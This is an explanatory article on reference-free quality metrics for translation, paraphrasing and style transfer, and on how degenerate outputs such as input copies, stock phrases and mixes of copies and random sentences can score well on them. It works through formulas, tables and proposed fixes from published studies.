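# Reference-free quality estimation and the degenerate outputs that score well on it

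## What a reference-free quality score is, and what a degenerate output is

Developers of translation programs, summarizers, grammar checkers and chatbots need to know whether the text their systems produce is any good. Human judges remain the standard, but they are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic metrics, which are functions that turn a piece of text into a number. A reference-based metric compares the text with one or more references, which are example answers that a person wrote for the same input. A reference-free metric computes the score from the input and the output alone. Researchers in machine translation call this quality estimation.

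A degenerate output is an obvious failure that can still score well on a reference-free metric. For example, some of these metrics give high scores to the output of a program that returns its input unchanged or answers everything with the same polite sentence, though any reader would see at once that the program has failed at its task.

*Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) defines a reference-free metric as q = f(x, ŷ), where x is the source sentence and ŷ the candidate translation. The classical reference-based metric is f(ŷ, r), with a reference translation r in place of the source. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition among metrics. An example in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) pairs the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano"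 ("We don't speak Italian") with the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" and a quality score of 25%. A reference-free metric has to compare the translation with the Italian source to reach a low score, while a reference-based metric can compare it with another English sentence.

The two types are less distinct than the formulas suggest, because some metrics take the source, the translation and the reference. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, tested how much one of these metrics, COMET, depends on the source and on the reference. They kept a good translation and replaced either its source or its reference with one from an unrelated example. For German into English, the wrong source lowered the average score from 0.89 to 0.85, while the wrong reference lowered it to 0.43. So a metric can take the source as input and make almost no use of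 it.

### Why people score without references

People usually score outputs without references because references are expensive to write and check, and many tasks need several per input because the same content can be expressed in many ways. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, a survey across translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks, add that for dialogue it is hard to say what a reference should be. Any number of replies to a remark are acceptable.

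A single reference can also misrepresent the input. Gain and colleagues give the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves open whose proposal it was. The reference translator may decide it was Mohan's, and a translation that keeps the ambiguity then looks like an error. References are also not reliably better than the translations they are used to judge. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined expert annotations from the 2022 to 2024 WMT campaigns, where annotators had marked errors in both human and machine translations. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Depending on the pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one marked error.

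There are also uses for which no reference could exist. A translation service choosing which of ten candidate translations to show a waiting customer has no time to commission a human translation for comparison. Ito and colleagues describe reference-free metrics being used for this kind of reranking, for filtering out bad training data, and as rewards in reinforcement learning, where training pushes a model toward outputs that score high. They point out that the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback are basically reference-free metrics fitted to human ratings.

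When a researcher uses a metric to score a few finished systems, it is applied only to the outputs those systems happened to produce. A reranker or a training run instead searches for outputs with high scores, and it may well find a worthless text that scores high if the search can reach one.

The last reason is that the scores often agree well with human judgement. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this agreement, a process called meta-evaluation, in *Is Reference Necessary in the Evaluation of NLG Systems?* They compared three reference-free metrics with five reference-based ones on eight datasets covering summarization, dialogue and turning structured data into sentences. The reference-free metrics did better on most of the datasets. On the coherence of news summaries, the reference-free metric BARTScore reached a rank correlation of 0.62 with human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement,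 0 none), against 0.22 for the best reference-based metric. But on one of the two dialogue datasets, BARTScore reached only 0.01, against 0.26 for the best reference-based metric. They also found that the agreement weakened as the systems being tested got better. They advise checking a reference-free metric on each new task before trusting it there, which seems sound.

### What the scores are made of

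*Omnilingual MT* (2026) traces reference-free metrics from hand-crafted features through neural networks to prompts for large language models, and all three approaches are still in use. When comparing them, it helps to distinguish two older notions, adequacy (whether the output preserves the meaning of the input) and fluency (whether it reads as natural, grammatical language). Gain and colleagues stress that a judge can assess fluency from the output alone but needs both the input and the output to assess adequacy.

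**Word overlap** is the simplest ingredient. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), proposed counting how many of a translation's words, word pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in a human reference. Each count, divided by the number of such runs in the translation, gives a precision p₁ to p₄. The score is their geometric mean times a brevity penalty:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

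The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when the translation is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference length and c is the translation length, both totaled over the whole test set. Counting the words a translation shares with the reference can rank a wrong translation above a correct one. If the reference is "We don't speak Italian," the correct translation "We do not speak Italian" shares three of its five words with it, while the incorrect "We don't speak Spanish" shares three of its four.

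BLEU's designers had to deal with degenerate outputs from the start. A "translation" consisting of the word "the" seven times has perfect word precision against any reference that contains "the". They capped the credit for each word at the number of times it occurs in a single reference, which reduced the example's precision from 7/7 to 2/7. The two-word output "of the" also had perfect precision, but the brevity penalty lowers its score. Both fixes use the reference, one to set the cap and the other to set the expected length, so a reference-free metric needs other safeguards.

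When the input and output are in the same language, a developer can measure the overlap between them without using a reference. Ito and colleagues list a variant of BLEU that does this.

**Embedding similarity** gives credit for related words as well as identical ones. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. BERTScore pairs each word of the output with similar words of the reference and averages the cosines, so "talk" earns partial credit where the reference has "speak". If the network covers several languages, it can be used to compare an Italian source with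 an English output without a reference. The weak point is the network. Ito and colleagues report that multilingual BERT, a common choice, does not align the embeddings of different languages well until the mapping is corrected.

**Perplexity** measures fluency, and lower is better. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. If all four words of a sentence have probability 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If one of them is out of place and has probability 1/32 instead, the perplexity rises to 4. The calculation doesn't use the input, so "We don't speak Spanish" can score as well as "We don't speak Italian", whatever the Italian source was. Some developers instead use a classifier trained on sentences that people have labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, which doesn't use the input either.

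**Regressors trained on human ratings** learn what matters from their training data. The developer collects many translations with the scores that people gave them and trains a neural network to predict the score. The COMET family is the best-known example. COMET-22 takes the source, the translation and a reference, while its sibling COMETKiwi takes only the source and translation. Given the Italian sentence and "I don't speak Spanish!", a good regressor would return a score close to the human one. The training ratings come from past WMT campaigns and cover the output of real translation systems, so the regressor's behavior on text that no such system would produce is unpredictable. Regressors can also miss errors in ordinary data. Ito and colleagues cite a comparison of data filters in which COMET-QE, an earlier reference-free member of the family, was good at detecting bad word order but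 poor at detecting numbers that differed between source and translation.

**Large language models as judges** can score translations without being trained to do so. The developer writes a prompt that contains the source and the translation and asks for a score, for example from 0 to 100. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that GEMBA, a set of simple prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, agreed best with human rankings of translation systems at the time. Two known drawbacks are that small changes to the prompt can move the score and that longer answers tend to get higher scores. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) also lists position bias, where the order of two candidates affects the verdict, and a preference for text from the judge's own model family.

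A reference-free score can also use tests of whether the input logically implies the output, or the probability that another generation model would assign to the output. A metric that uses this probability is itself a generator.

### Scoring systems and scoring sentences

A metric can be used to compare two systems over a whole test set (the system level) or two outputs for the same input (the sentence level, or segment level, since the units in recent WMT tests are whole paragraphs). A metric that agrees well with human judgments at the system level may not do so at the sentence level. Papineni and colleagues claimed only system-level agreement for BLEU. In their example, a translation containing "East Asian economy" gets a lower BLEU score if every reference has "economy of East Asia" instead. The penalty is unfair to that sentence, but it affects all systems about equally and averages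 out over a large test set.

*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces the 2026 WMT competition's system-level and segment-level results for eight translation directions. The system-level column measures how far metric and human ratings support the same conclusions about pairs of systems. The segment-level column measures how well differences in metric scores between translations correlate with differences in human scores. A value of 1 is perfect in both columns.

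| Metric | Kind | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | language model as judge | no | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | language model as judge | no | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | overlap of letter sequences | yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | language model as judge | no | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | regressor | yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
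| BERTScore | embedding similarity | yes | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMETKiwi | regressor | no | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The strongest judges beat every reference-based metric in the table without using a reference, but the judge built on an older, smaller model does not. There are two reasons to treat this comparison with caution. According to WMT (2026), the organizers produced the 2026 references by correcting machine translations or by synthetic generation, whereas in earlier years translators worked from scratch. Also, a year earlier, Lavie and colleagues found that simple reference-based metrics outperformed the language models at the segment level, though on other languages and with a different measure.

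To show when a test is too easy, the organizers of the 2025 evaluation included Sentinel-cand, a metric that scores a translation without access to the source or the reference. They were glad to see it rank low, but it still ranked above COMETKiwi, at 0.572 against 0.526 for systems and 0.494 against 0.484 for segments. A metric can therefore match an established estimator on human agreement while having no means of telling whether the output is related to the input. The outputs in such a test come from some twenty working translation systems per language pair, which rarely produce an unrelated sentence. Lavie and colleagues report that, on test items built to expose weaknesses, metrics were susceptible to fluent text with irrelevant content.

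Averaging does not help here either. The bad luck with "East Asian economy" cancels out because it affects every system alike. But a program that always returns its input gets a score that is too high by the same amount on every sentence, so its average is too high by that amount as well.

### Four outputs for one sentence

A grammar checker given the input "She go to work on Monday." should correct the verb and leave the rest alone. Its developer might score the output without references, using a similarity term, which measures how close the output is to the input, and a fluency term, which measures how well the output reads. Both terms are sensible, because a correction should stay close to what the writer wrote and be good English.

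| Output | Similarity term | Fluency term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She went to work on Monday." (honest correction) | satisfied, apart from the verb | satisfied | error repaired, meaning kept |
| "She go to work on Monday." (copy) | satisfied completely | failed | nothing repaired |
| "She goes to work on Sunday." (fluent near-copy) | largely satisfied | satisfied | error repaired, meaning changed |
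| "Thank you very much." (fixed output) | failed | satisfied | input ignored |

An unchanged copy of the input gets the highest possible score on the similarity term. Every real correction changes the text, so it lowers that score a little. Researchers often run a program that returns its input unchanged, called a copy baseline, to see what score it gets.

The output "Thank you very much." exploits the fluency term. Fluency does not depend on the input, so a program can return this sentence for every input and get the same high fluency score each time. The sentence may score better than a real correction, because a stock phrase that appears often in a language model's training data may well have lower perplexity.

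The near-copy is harder to catch. It reads perfectly and shares most of its words with the input, but it puts the woman at work on the wrong day. This is meaning drift, a change of meaning that the task did not call for. Word overlap counts the new day as one changed word, no worse than the changed verb. An embedding may reflect the change even less, because weekday names appear in similar sentences. To catch it, a metric would have to give some words more weight than others, and neither of the two terms is designed to do that.

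Comparing outputs with a reference would easily catch the copy and the stock phrase, but it would again penalize good corrections that differ from the reference. "She goes to work on Monday" is as good a correction as the one with "went", yet it would score lower if the only reference used "went". Without a reference, whether the score catches degenerate outputs depends on its terms and on the rule that combines them into one number, such as a sum, a product or a cut-off that the output must pass.

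The copy fails on fluency here only because the input was faulty. In paraphrasing, where the task is to reword a sentence, the input is usually good English already, so a copy of it satisfies both terms.

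## Paraphrasing: copying the input

A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence and changes its wording. Similarity and fluency terms don't measure new wording, so a copy can do well on both. *SMCLM* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas and Poświata, 2025) compared a copy baseline with ten paraphrasing systems and two ChatGPT models on questions from Quora. The copies scored 88 out of 100 on a fluency classifier, higher than six of the ten paraphrasing systems.

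### Copies that outscored trained systems

In *Polly Want a Cracker*, Mao and Lee (2019) tested the copy baseline on three collections of paraphrases. The Quora collection contains pairs of questions that people marked as duplicates, the Twitter collection contains pairs of tweets that link to the same web page, and the MSCOCO collection contains pairs of captions that different people wrote for the same image. Mao and Lee scored the copies with BLEU, METEOR (which also accepts synonyms) and TER (the number of edits that turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference), and compared them with the best results published by other researchers.

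| Collection | Metric | Best published system | Copy of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | BLEU | 45.74 | 65.26 |
| Twitter | METEOR | 20.18 | 41.73 |
| Quora | BLEU | 43.54 | 41.59 |
| Quora | METEOR | 33.6 | 38.60 |
| Quora | TER (lower is better) | 39.5 | 45.22 |
| MSCOCO | BLEU | 44.0 | 19.0 |
| MSCOCO | METEOR | 34.7 | 23.9 |
| MSCOCO | TER (lower is better) | 37.1 | 70.4 |

All three metrics use references, so copying is not a problem only for reference-free metrics. A copy scores well when the references resemble the input. Duplicate questions on Quora tend to share much of their wording, so a system that rewords a question thoroughly also moves away from the reference. About 64% of the Quora questions have only one reference, so the new wording is unlikely to match any reference. The copy lost on MSCOCO because people describing the same picture choose different words and often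 mention different things. This also makes the captions doubtful paraphrases. Mao and Lee cite a human evaluation that rated the captions' relevance to each other at 3.38 out of 5, against 4.82 for the Quora pairs.

The earlier researchers had not said which sentences they tested on, so Mao and Lee scored the copies on the whole Quora and Twitter collections. They then drew hundreds of random test sets and found that the choice hardly mattered. In 250 draws from the Twitter collection, the copies' lowest BLEU score was 74.01, far above the published 45.74.

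Mao and Lee also damaged the copies by cutting words from the start of each sentence. On Twitter, the copies still beat the published BLEU score with 42% of the input gone and the published METEOR score with 56% gone, even though a tweet missing its first half is not a paraphrase. They suggest that the trained systems may also be copying most of the input, or that BLEU and METEOR are the wrong metrics for this task. Both could be true, but the scores alone can't settle this, and the earlier papers printed only a few sample outputs.

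*Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models* (Niu, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern on Quora questions. Copying the input scored 30.4 BLEU, against 22.3 for the best trained system in the comparison. Copying also scored higher on iBLEU, which subtracts a penalty for overlap with the input and so should have marked it down. The copy's iBLEU was about six points below its BLEU, and the trained system's was about five points below, so the penalty did little to distinguish them.

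On a second collection, ParaNMT, the copy's BLEU score was only 18.4, against 30.9 for a supervised system. Niu and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison. The other systems each submitted ten candidates, and only the one closest to the reference was scored. The supervised system's developers had also filtered the collection to keep references whose sentence structure differed from the input's.

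### BERT-iBLEU, which gives a copy zero

Niu and colleagues proposed a reference-free metric that measures both halves of the task. The similarity term is BERTScore between the input and the output, with more weight on rare words, since these often carry the key information. The other term starts from self-BLEU, which is the BLEU score of the output with the input in place of the reference. (Perełkiewicz and colleagues use this name for the overlap among several candidates, and call overlap with the input oriBLEU.) One minus self-BLEU then measures how far the wording has changed. BERT-iBLEU is the weighted harmonic mean of the two:

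BERT-iBLEU = (β + 1) / (β / BERTScore + 1 / (1 − self-BLEU))

Niu and colleagues set the weight β to 4. For a copy, BERTScore and self-BLEU are both 1, so the last fraction has a zero denominator. As an output approaches a copy, that fraction grows without limit and the whole score falls to 0. An ordinary weighted average of the same two terms would instead give the copy (4 × 1 + 0) / 5, or 0.8.

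The next table uses invented BERTScore and self-BLEU values to show how the formula behaves. The last column repeats the calculation with a weight of 2.

| Output | BERTScore | self-BLEU | BERT-iBLEU, β = 4 | BERT-iBLEU, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copy | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Good paraphrase | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Drifted sentence | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

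The near-copy now scores well below the good paraphrase. But the drifted sentence, which has lost part of the meaning, comes within 0.01 of it. Its BERTScore is a little lower, but it makes up most of the difference by sharing almost no words with the input. Below a weight of about 3.5, it scores higher than the good paraphrase. Perełkiewicz and colleagues use a weight of 2, because BERTScore was on average twice as high as the word overlap in their human-made and ChatGPT-made reference pairs. The fix for copying therefore allows some meaning drift, and how much it allows depends on a weight that researchers set by matching the ranges of the two terms.

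A paraphrase that drifts from the input's meaning can plausibly keep a high BERTScore, because BERTScore varies little between outputs. In the Quora results of Perełkiewicz and colleagues, two systems had almost the same average BERTScore with the input, 86.3 and 86.4, but their average similarities to it were 55 and 76 when measured with whole-sentence embeddings. Similarities based on whole-sentence embeddings are sometimes wrong too, but a gap that large suggests that one system strayed much further from the meaning and that BERTScore didn't reflect the difference.

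They also saw some drift in their own outputs. Their system wrote five candidates for each input, and they kept the one that scored best on a variant of BERT-iBLEU that uses whole-sentence embeddings. For "Soccer players in orange and grey uniforms on a field", the selected candidate put the team in orange and yellow. For an input about a stop sign propped against a building, it put the sign upside-down in the grass. They report that the system also altered names and numbers.

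Niu and colleagues used BERT-iBLEU in a similar way, to rank candidates when they generated training data. Their system scored 83.1 on the metric, against 68.7 for a supervised system, and part of that lead may come from using the same metric to select the training data. But annotators also preferred the new system's output, choosing it in 41% of comparisons and the supervised system's in 31%.

To test whether BERT-iBLEU agrees with people, two annotators chose the better of two paraphrases. When the annotators agreed with each other, BERT-iBLEU gave their choice the higher score 68.9% of the time, compared with 45.3% for BLEU and 39.4% for iBLEU. Choosing at random would match the annotators about half the time at best, so BLEU was useless here and BERT-iBLEU moderately good. The metric's designers ran this test themselves, and they didn't include any copies of the input among the outputs.

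### ParaScore and the limit on credit for difference

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*, ran a larger comparison in which BERT-iBLEU did less well. They used 7,159 English candidates from Twitter and about 5,500 Chinese ones, each with a human quality score between 0 and 1. They applied each metric twice, comparing the candidate once with a reference and once with the input. Most metrics agreed better with the human scores when they used the input. BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.470 to 0.491 on the English data and from 0.332 to 0.397 on the Chinese data. BLEU's correlation on the English data was slightly negative either way.

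Shen and colleagues' explanation is that these metrics work best when the two texts they compare share many words. They split the candidates by whether their wording was closer to the reference or to the input. Reference-based scoring was better for candidates closer to the reference, and reference-free scoring was better for those closer to the input. Reference-free scoring did better overall because 54% of the English candidates and 84% of the Chinese ones were closer to the input. A different mix of candidates could well reverse the result.

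They then tested how much changing the wording improves human judges' ratings of a paraphrase. To separate this from meaning, they picked pairs of candidates that were about equally close to the input in meaning but differed from it in wording by different amounts. They measured the difference in wording as edit distance divided by the length of the longer sentence, so a copy scores 0. When at least one candidate was within 0.35 of the input, the one with more changes tended to get the higher human score, with a correlation of about 0.65. When both were further away, the correlation was close to zero. For example, the input "NLP is a potential research field" with only "potential" replaced by "promising" had a distance of 0.21 and a human score of 0.4. Two more thorough rewordings, at distances of 0.53 and 0.79, both scored 1.0.

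The metric they built on this, ParaScore, stops giving credit for difference at 0.35. In its reference-free form it is

ParaScore = BERTScore(input, output) + ω · D

where ω is a weight and D depends on the edit distance d. Up to 0.35, D rises in a straight line from −1 for a copy to 0.35, and beyond that it stays at 0.35. The version with a reference uses whichever BERTScore is higher, the one with the input or the one with the reference.

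If the good paraphrase and the drifted sentence in the invented examples both have a distance above 0.35, this rule scores the good paraphrase 0.05 higher at any weight, because the drifted sentence no longer gains from sharing even fewer words with the input. The rule excludes copies less reliably than BERT-iBLEU does, because it adds the terms. A copy scores 1 − ω and the good paraphrase scores 0.90 + 0.35ω, so the copy still scores higher if ω is below about 0.07.

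On the original data, the reference-free ParaScore barely improved on plain BERTScore computed against the input (0.492 against 0.491 in English, 0.398 against 0.397 in Chinese). BERT-iBLEU did slightly worse than both. Penalizing copying therefore did not help, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that their data give too little weight to new wording.

So they added copies of a fifth of the input sentences as candidates and gave them a human score of 0. In English, that is about 150 copies among more than 7,000 candidates. BERTScore's correlation with human scores fell from 0.491 to 0.316 when it compared candidates with the input, but only from 0.470 to 0.427 when it compared them with a reference. Adding about 2% copies was enough to reverse the finding that reference-free scoring is better, at least for this metric. The reference-free ParaScore held steady at 0.496.

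BERT-iBLEU fell to 0.327 in the same test. This is hard to explain, since the formula gives an exact copy 0, which is also the human score these copies received, and it makes the comparison between ParaScore and BERT-iBLEU on the extended data less convincing. Shen and colleagues call this way of adding copies a toy method and ask for a better benchmark.

### Other ways to keep copies out

Patil, Singh and Joshi (2022), in *Understanding Metrics for Paraphrasing*, use the human paraphrases in a collection to set how much overlap with the input is too much. Their metric multiplies a word-overlap score by several factors, one of which measures novelty. This factor stays at 1 until the output overlaps with the input more than the human paraphrases do on average. It then falls, slowly at first, to 0 for a copy. In a collection of news sentences the average overlap is 0.66, so an output at 0.83,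 halfway to a copy, gets a factor of 0.75. Because the factors are multiplied, a copy scores 0 overall, as in BERT-iBLEU. But the metric only counts words, so replacing one name with another lowers the score no more than replacing a word with its synonym. Patil and colleagues leave detecting contradictions to future work.

Another option is to filter outputs by their similarity to the input. *Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a training reward that accepts this similarity only between a minimum and a maximum. The minimum excludes random sentences and the maximum excludes copies, but a near-copy just below the maximum still passes.

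*Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation* (2020) avoids a combined score. It adjusts its system until the outputs overlap with the inputs as much as a rival system's do, then has people rate the meaning and grammar of both systems' outputs. With the overlap equal, neither system can win by copying more. This seems the cleanest of these comparisons, but it requires a system with an adjustable penalty for overlap, and it can't score a single sentence.

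### Paraphrase evaluation in 2025 and 2026

The old metrics are still in use, often alongside newer ones. Perełkiewicz and colleagues report BLEU, ROUGE (an overlap metric from summarization) and BERTScore along with BERT-iBLEU, and their copy baseline shows how much the choice of metric matters. On Quora questions, GPT-4o-mini wrote fluent paraphrases with new wording, but it scored 8.2 on BLEU while the copy scored 36.5. On BERT-iBLEU, GPT-4o-mini scored 86.2 and the copy scored 0. They recommend metrics that measure meaning and wording together.

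Researchers are also working on the similarity term. *PAM* (Sousa and Lopes Cardoso, 2025) converts texts into graphs of who did what to whom and compares the graphs instead of the words, which should make the score less dependent on wording. But a copy has the same graph as its input, so such a metric still needs a separate check for copying.

Large language models have become a common alternative as judges. *ParaFusion* (2024) describes an early version in which GPT-4 rated meaning, variety of words, variety of sentence structure and grammar on separate scales. A copy should get a top mark for meaning and a low one for variety, which would make it easy to spot. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) describes a simpler method in which GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each choose the better of two paraphrases on a given criterion. Using judges from two model families reduces the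 influence of one model's biases, but a choice between two outputs can't reveal that both are near-copies. Ito and colleagues add that companies often update the models behind such judges, which makes results hard to reproduce.

Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *-PLUIE*, tested whether judges notice small changes of meaning. They took French sentences in which people had replaced words with either synonyms or paronyms, which are words that look alike but mean different things, like "eminent" and "imminent" in English. A paronym swap produces a near-copy with the wrong meaning. For each older metric, the researchers looked for the cut-off that best separated paraphrases from the rest. BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore did no better than calling every pair a paraphrase, which is right only for the 33% of pairs that were real paraphrases.

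The judges were open models, Phi-4 and Llama 3, answering yes or no. Some wrote out the answer, while for others the researchers read the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", which is several times faster. Both methods were right in 70% to 75% of cases, far better than the older metrics, but answering "no" every time would have been right in 66%. These models are small by 2026 standards, and stronger ones may do better. *PARAPHRASUS* (2025), a benchmark built from ten datasets, found that models that detect paraphrases show trade-offs across the datasets that no single dataset reveals, which is another reason not to generalize from one test.

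## Style transfer: mixing copies with unrelated sentences

Style transfer means rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its meaning, such as turning a casual message into a formal one. Copying the input is a weaker exploit here than in paraphrasing, because a copy keeps the old style and researchers usually check style. But a program that copies some inputs and returns unrelated sentences for the rest has outscored published systems.

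### Three scores that pull against each other

Researchers usually score style transfer on style accuracy, similarity to the input, and fluency. Style accuracy is the share of outputs that a classifier, trained on examples of both styles, assigns to the target style. Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, computed all three without references. For similarity, they averaged the word embeddings in each sentence, giving rare words more weight, and took the cosine between input and output. They measured fluency by perplexity.

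They added the last two terms because a program can get high style accuracy while ignoring its input. They followed a program as it learned to turn negative reviews into positive ones. Early in training, when style accuracy was 0.87 and similarity was 0.65, it turned "the host that walked us to the table and left without a word" into "the food is the best and the food is the". After fifteen times as much training, its output for the same sentence was "the host that walked through to the table and are quite perfect!" Similarity had risen to 0.81, but style accuracy had dropped to 0.58.

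Part of this conflict comes from the choice of task, since turning a complaint into praise necessarily changes its meaning. But the scores also conflict when only the style should change. *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (Pang, 2019) gives the example of modernizing a Dickens-style sentence, "Oliver deemed the gathering in York a great success". A person might write "Oliver thought the gathering was successful". However, a classifier trained on Dickens's novels may treat the name Oliver as a sign of Dickens, because it appears so often in *Oliver Twist*. A program could therefore score higher on style with "Karl enjoyed the party in LA", which is modern English about a different person, event and city.

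Fluency can conflict with similarity for the same reason. If the language model that computes perplexity was trained mostly on modern fiction, keeping Dickens's names and places raises the perplexity.

Either score alone can easily mislead researchers. Pang compared several systems on restaurant reviews, using BLEU against human-written references. Unchanged inputs scored 31.4, while the best of the trained systems scored 22.5. The classifier assigned only 2.4% of the unchanged inputs to the target style, against 84% of that system's outputs. Anyone who sees both scores will reject the copies, but a developer who wants to rank many systems needs a single number.

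### A program that does no style transfer

Researchers usually averaged each score over the whole test set, then combined the averages into a single number. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, built a deliberately useless program to show how this can go wrong. For each input, it either returns the input unchanged or picks a random sentence from a collection in the target style. They tuned the probability of copying on separate data, which gave 0.4 for a formality task and 0.5 for a Shakespeare task.

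They compared this mix with two published systems, UNMT (2019) and DLSM (2020), and with their own system, STRAP. Their fluency term was the share of outputs that a classifier accepted as grammatical. The table shows the results on the formality task.

| System | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Geometric mean of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 |
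| Mix of copies and random sentences | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 |

The last column is the cube root of the product of the three averages. For the mix, this is

(58.9 × 38.9 × 89.1)^(1/3) = 58.9

The mix therefore beat both published systems, though only by 0.2 and 0.4 points. On the Shakespeare task, it scored 51.6, above UNMT's 50.8 but below DLSM's 53.5. STRAP scored far higher than the mix on both tasks, so the exploit beats only weak systems.

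The mix scored lower than both published systems, UNMT and DLSM, on style accuracy and similarity. It scored higher on fluency because people wrote every sentence it returns, while the two systems often produced ungrammatical text. If the geometric mean included only style accuracy and similarity, the mix would score 47.9, against 62.1 for UNMT and 61.0 for DLSM. The mix came first overall only because the mean also included fluency, which should have made the evaluation more complete.

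The program that does no style transfer was also being compared with weak published systems. Annotators judged fewer than a quarter of those systems' outputs on the formality task to be paraphrases of the inputs.

Krishna and colleagues calculated the similarity scores in the table by comparing each output with a human rewrite, so the scores are not reference-free, and the copy scores 80.1 instead of 100. In a later comparison, between Shakespeare and tweets, they measured similarity to the input, and the copy scored 100. The mix might also score higher on that measure, since two-fifths of its outputs on the formality task are copies, but they did not test it in that comparison.

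### Why the order of averaging matters

Suppose a program receives two inputs, copies the first and returns a random sentence in the target style for the second. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copy scores 0 for style, 1 for similarity and 1 for fluency, while the random sentence scores 1, 0 and 1. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and their geometric mean is 0.63. Neither output is useful, but the copy raises the average similarity score and the random sentence raises the average style score.

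Suppose another program rewrites both inputs in the target style, but clumsily, and gets 1 for style, 0.5 for similarity and 0.5 for fluency on each. The geometric mean of its averages is also 0.63, so the two programs tie.

Krishna and colleagues proposed multiplying the three scores for each sentence first and averaging the products afterwards:

J = average over all sentences of (style × similarity × fluency)

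In their version, style and fluency are either 0 or 1 for each sentence, so an output in the wrong style or with bad grammar scores 0 whatever its similarity. This resembles BERT-iBLEU, where failing completely on one term also brings the whole score to 0. In the small example, the mix now gets 0 and the clumsy program gets 0.25. The new score also separated the systems in the experiment:

| System | J, formality | J, Shakespeare |
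|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Mix of copies and random sentences | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| UNMT | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| DLSM | 18.6 | 16.3 |
| STRAP | 45.5 | 34.7 |

We can also use the formality results to estimate how the random sentences would score without the copies. Copies make up about 40% of the mix, so the random sentences must have averaged about 94.7 on style, 11.4 on similarity and 89.6 on fluency. The geometric mean of these numbers is about 46, and the copies alone score 33.3. The mix of these two useless programs scored 58.9, higher than either on its own.

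This cannot happen with J. J is an average over sentences, so the J of a mix is the weighted average of the J of its parts. On the formality task, that is about 0.4 × 4.2 + 0.6 × 9.4, or 7.3. A mix therefore cannot score higher than the better of its two parts. On the Shakespeare task, the program would have scored higher by copying every sentence.

The same researchers designed STRAP and J, and STRAP leads by more on J than on the older score. But human ratings support the ranking. When annotators rated meaning and grammar and a classifier scored style, STRAP scored 41.3 on the formality task, against 10.0 for DLSM and 7.3 for UNMT.

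Of the 23 style transfer papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed, only five combined the scores at all, and only three did so sentence by sentence. Those three used a method that works only with human ratings. Most of the others reported average scores in separate columns, leaving readers to combine them. A reader who does this can overrate a system that mixes copies with unrelated sentences, just as the geometric mean does.

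Li, Feng and Ou (2021), in *SE-DAE*, still used the older method, combining average style accuracy and average BLEU by a geometric mean. On reviews, their copy baseline had a higher BLEU score (58.6) than any of the twelve earlier systems they listed, but its style accuracy was only 2.5, so its geometric mean was 12.1, lower than all twelve. This result makes the combined score look safer than it is. If BLEU falls in proportion to the share of copies, a half-and-half mix of copies and unrelated sentences would score about 38, three times as much as the copy baseline. The mix would still score lower than ten of the twelve systems, probably because the combined score has no fluency term that the mix could exploit.

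Another possible fix is to set minimum scores. Pang and Gimpel subtracted a threshold from each score before taking the geometric mean, so that an output below the threshold gets 0. With the values they fitted, style accuracy has to exceed 63 and similarity 71. The fluency term is highest at a perplexity of 30 and falls on either side, because they found that text with abnormally low perplexity usually consisted of common phrases that made no sense together. This should help against stock sentences. A half-and-half mix would probably have a style accuracy of about 50, so it would score 0 even if a researcher averaged the scores before combining them.

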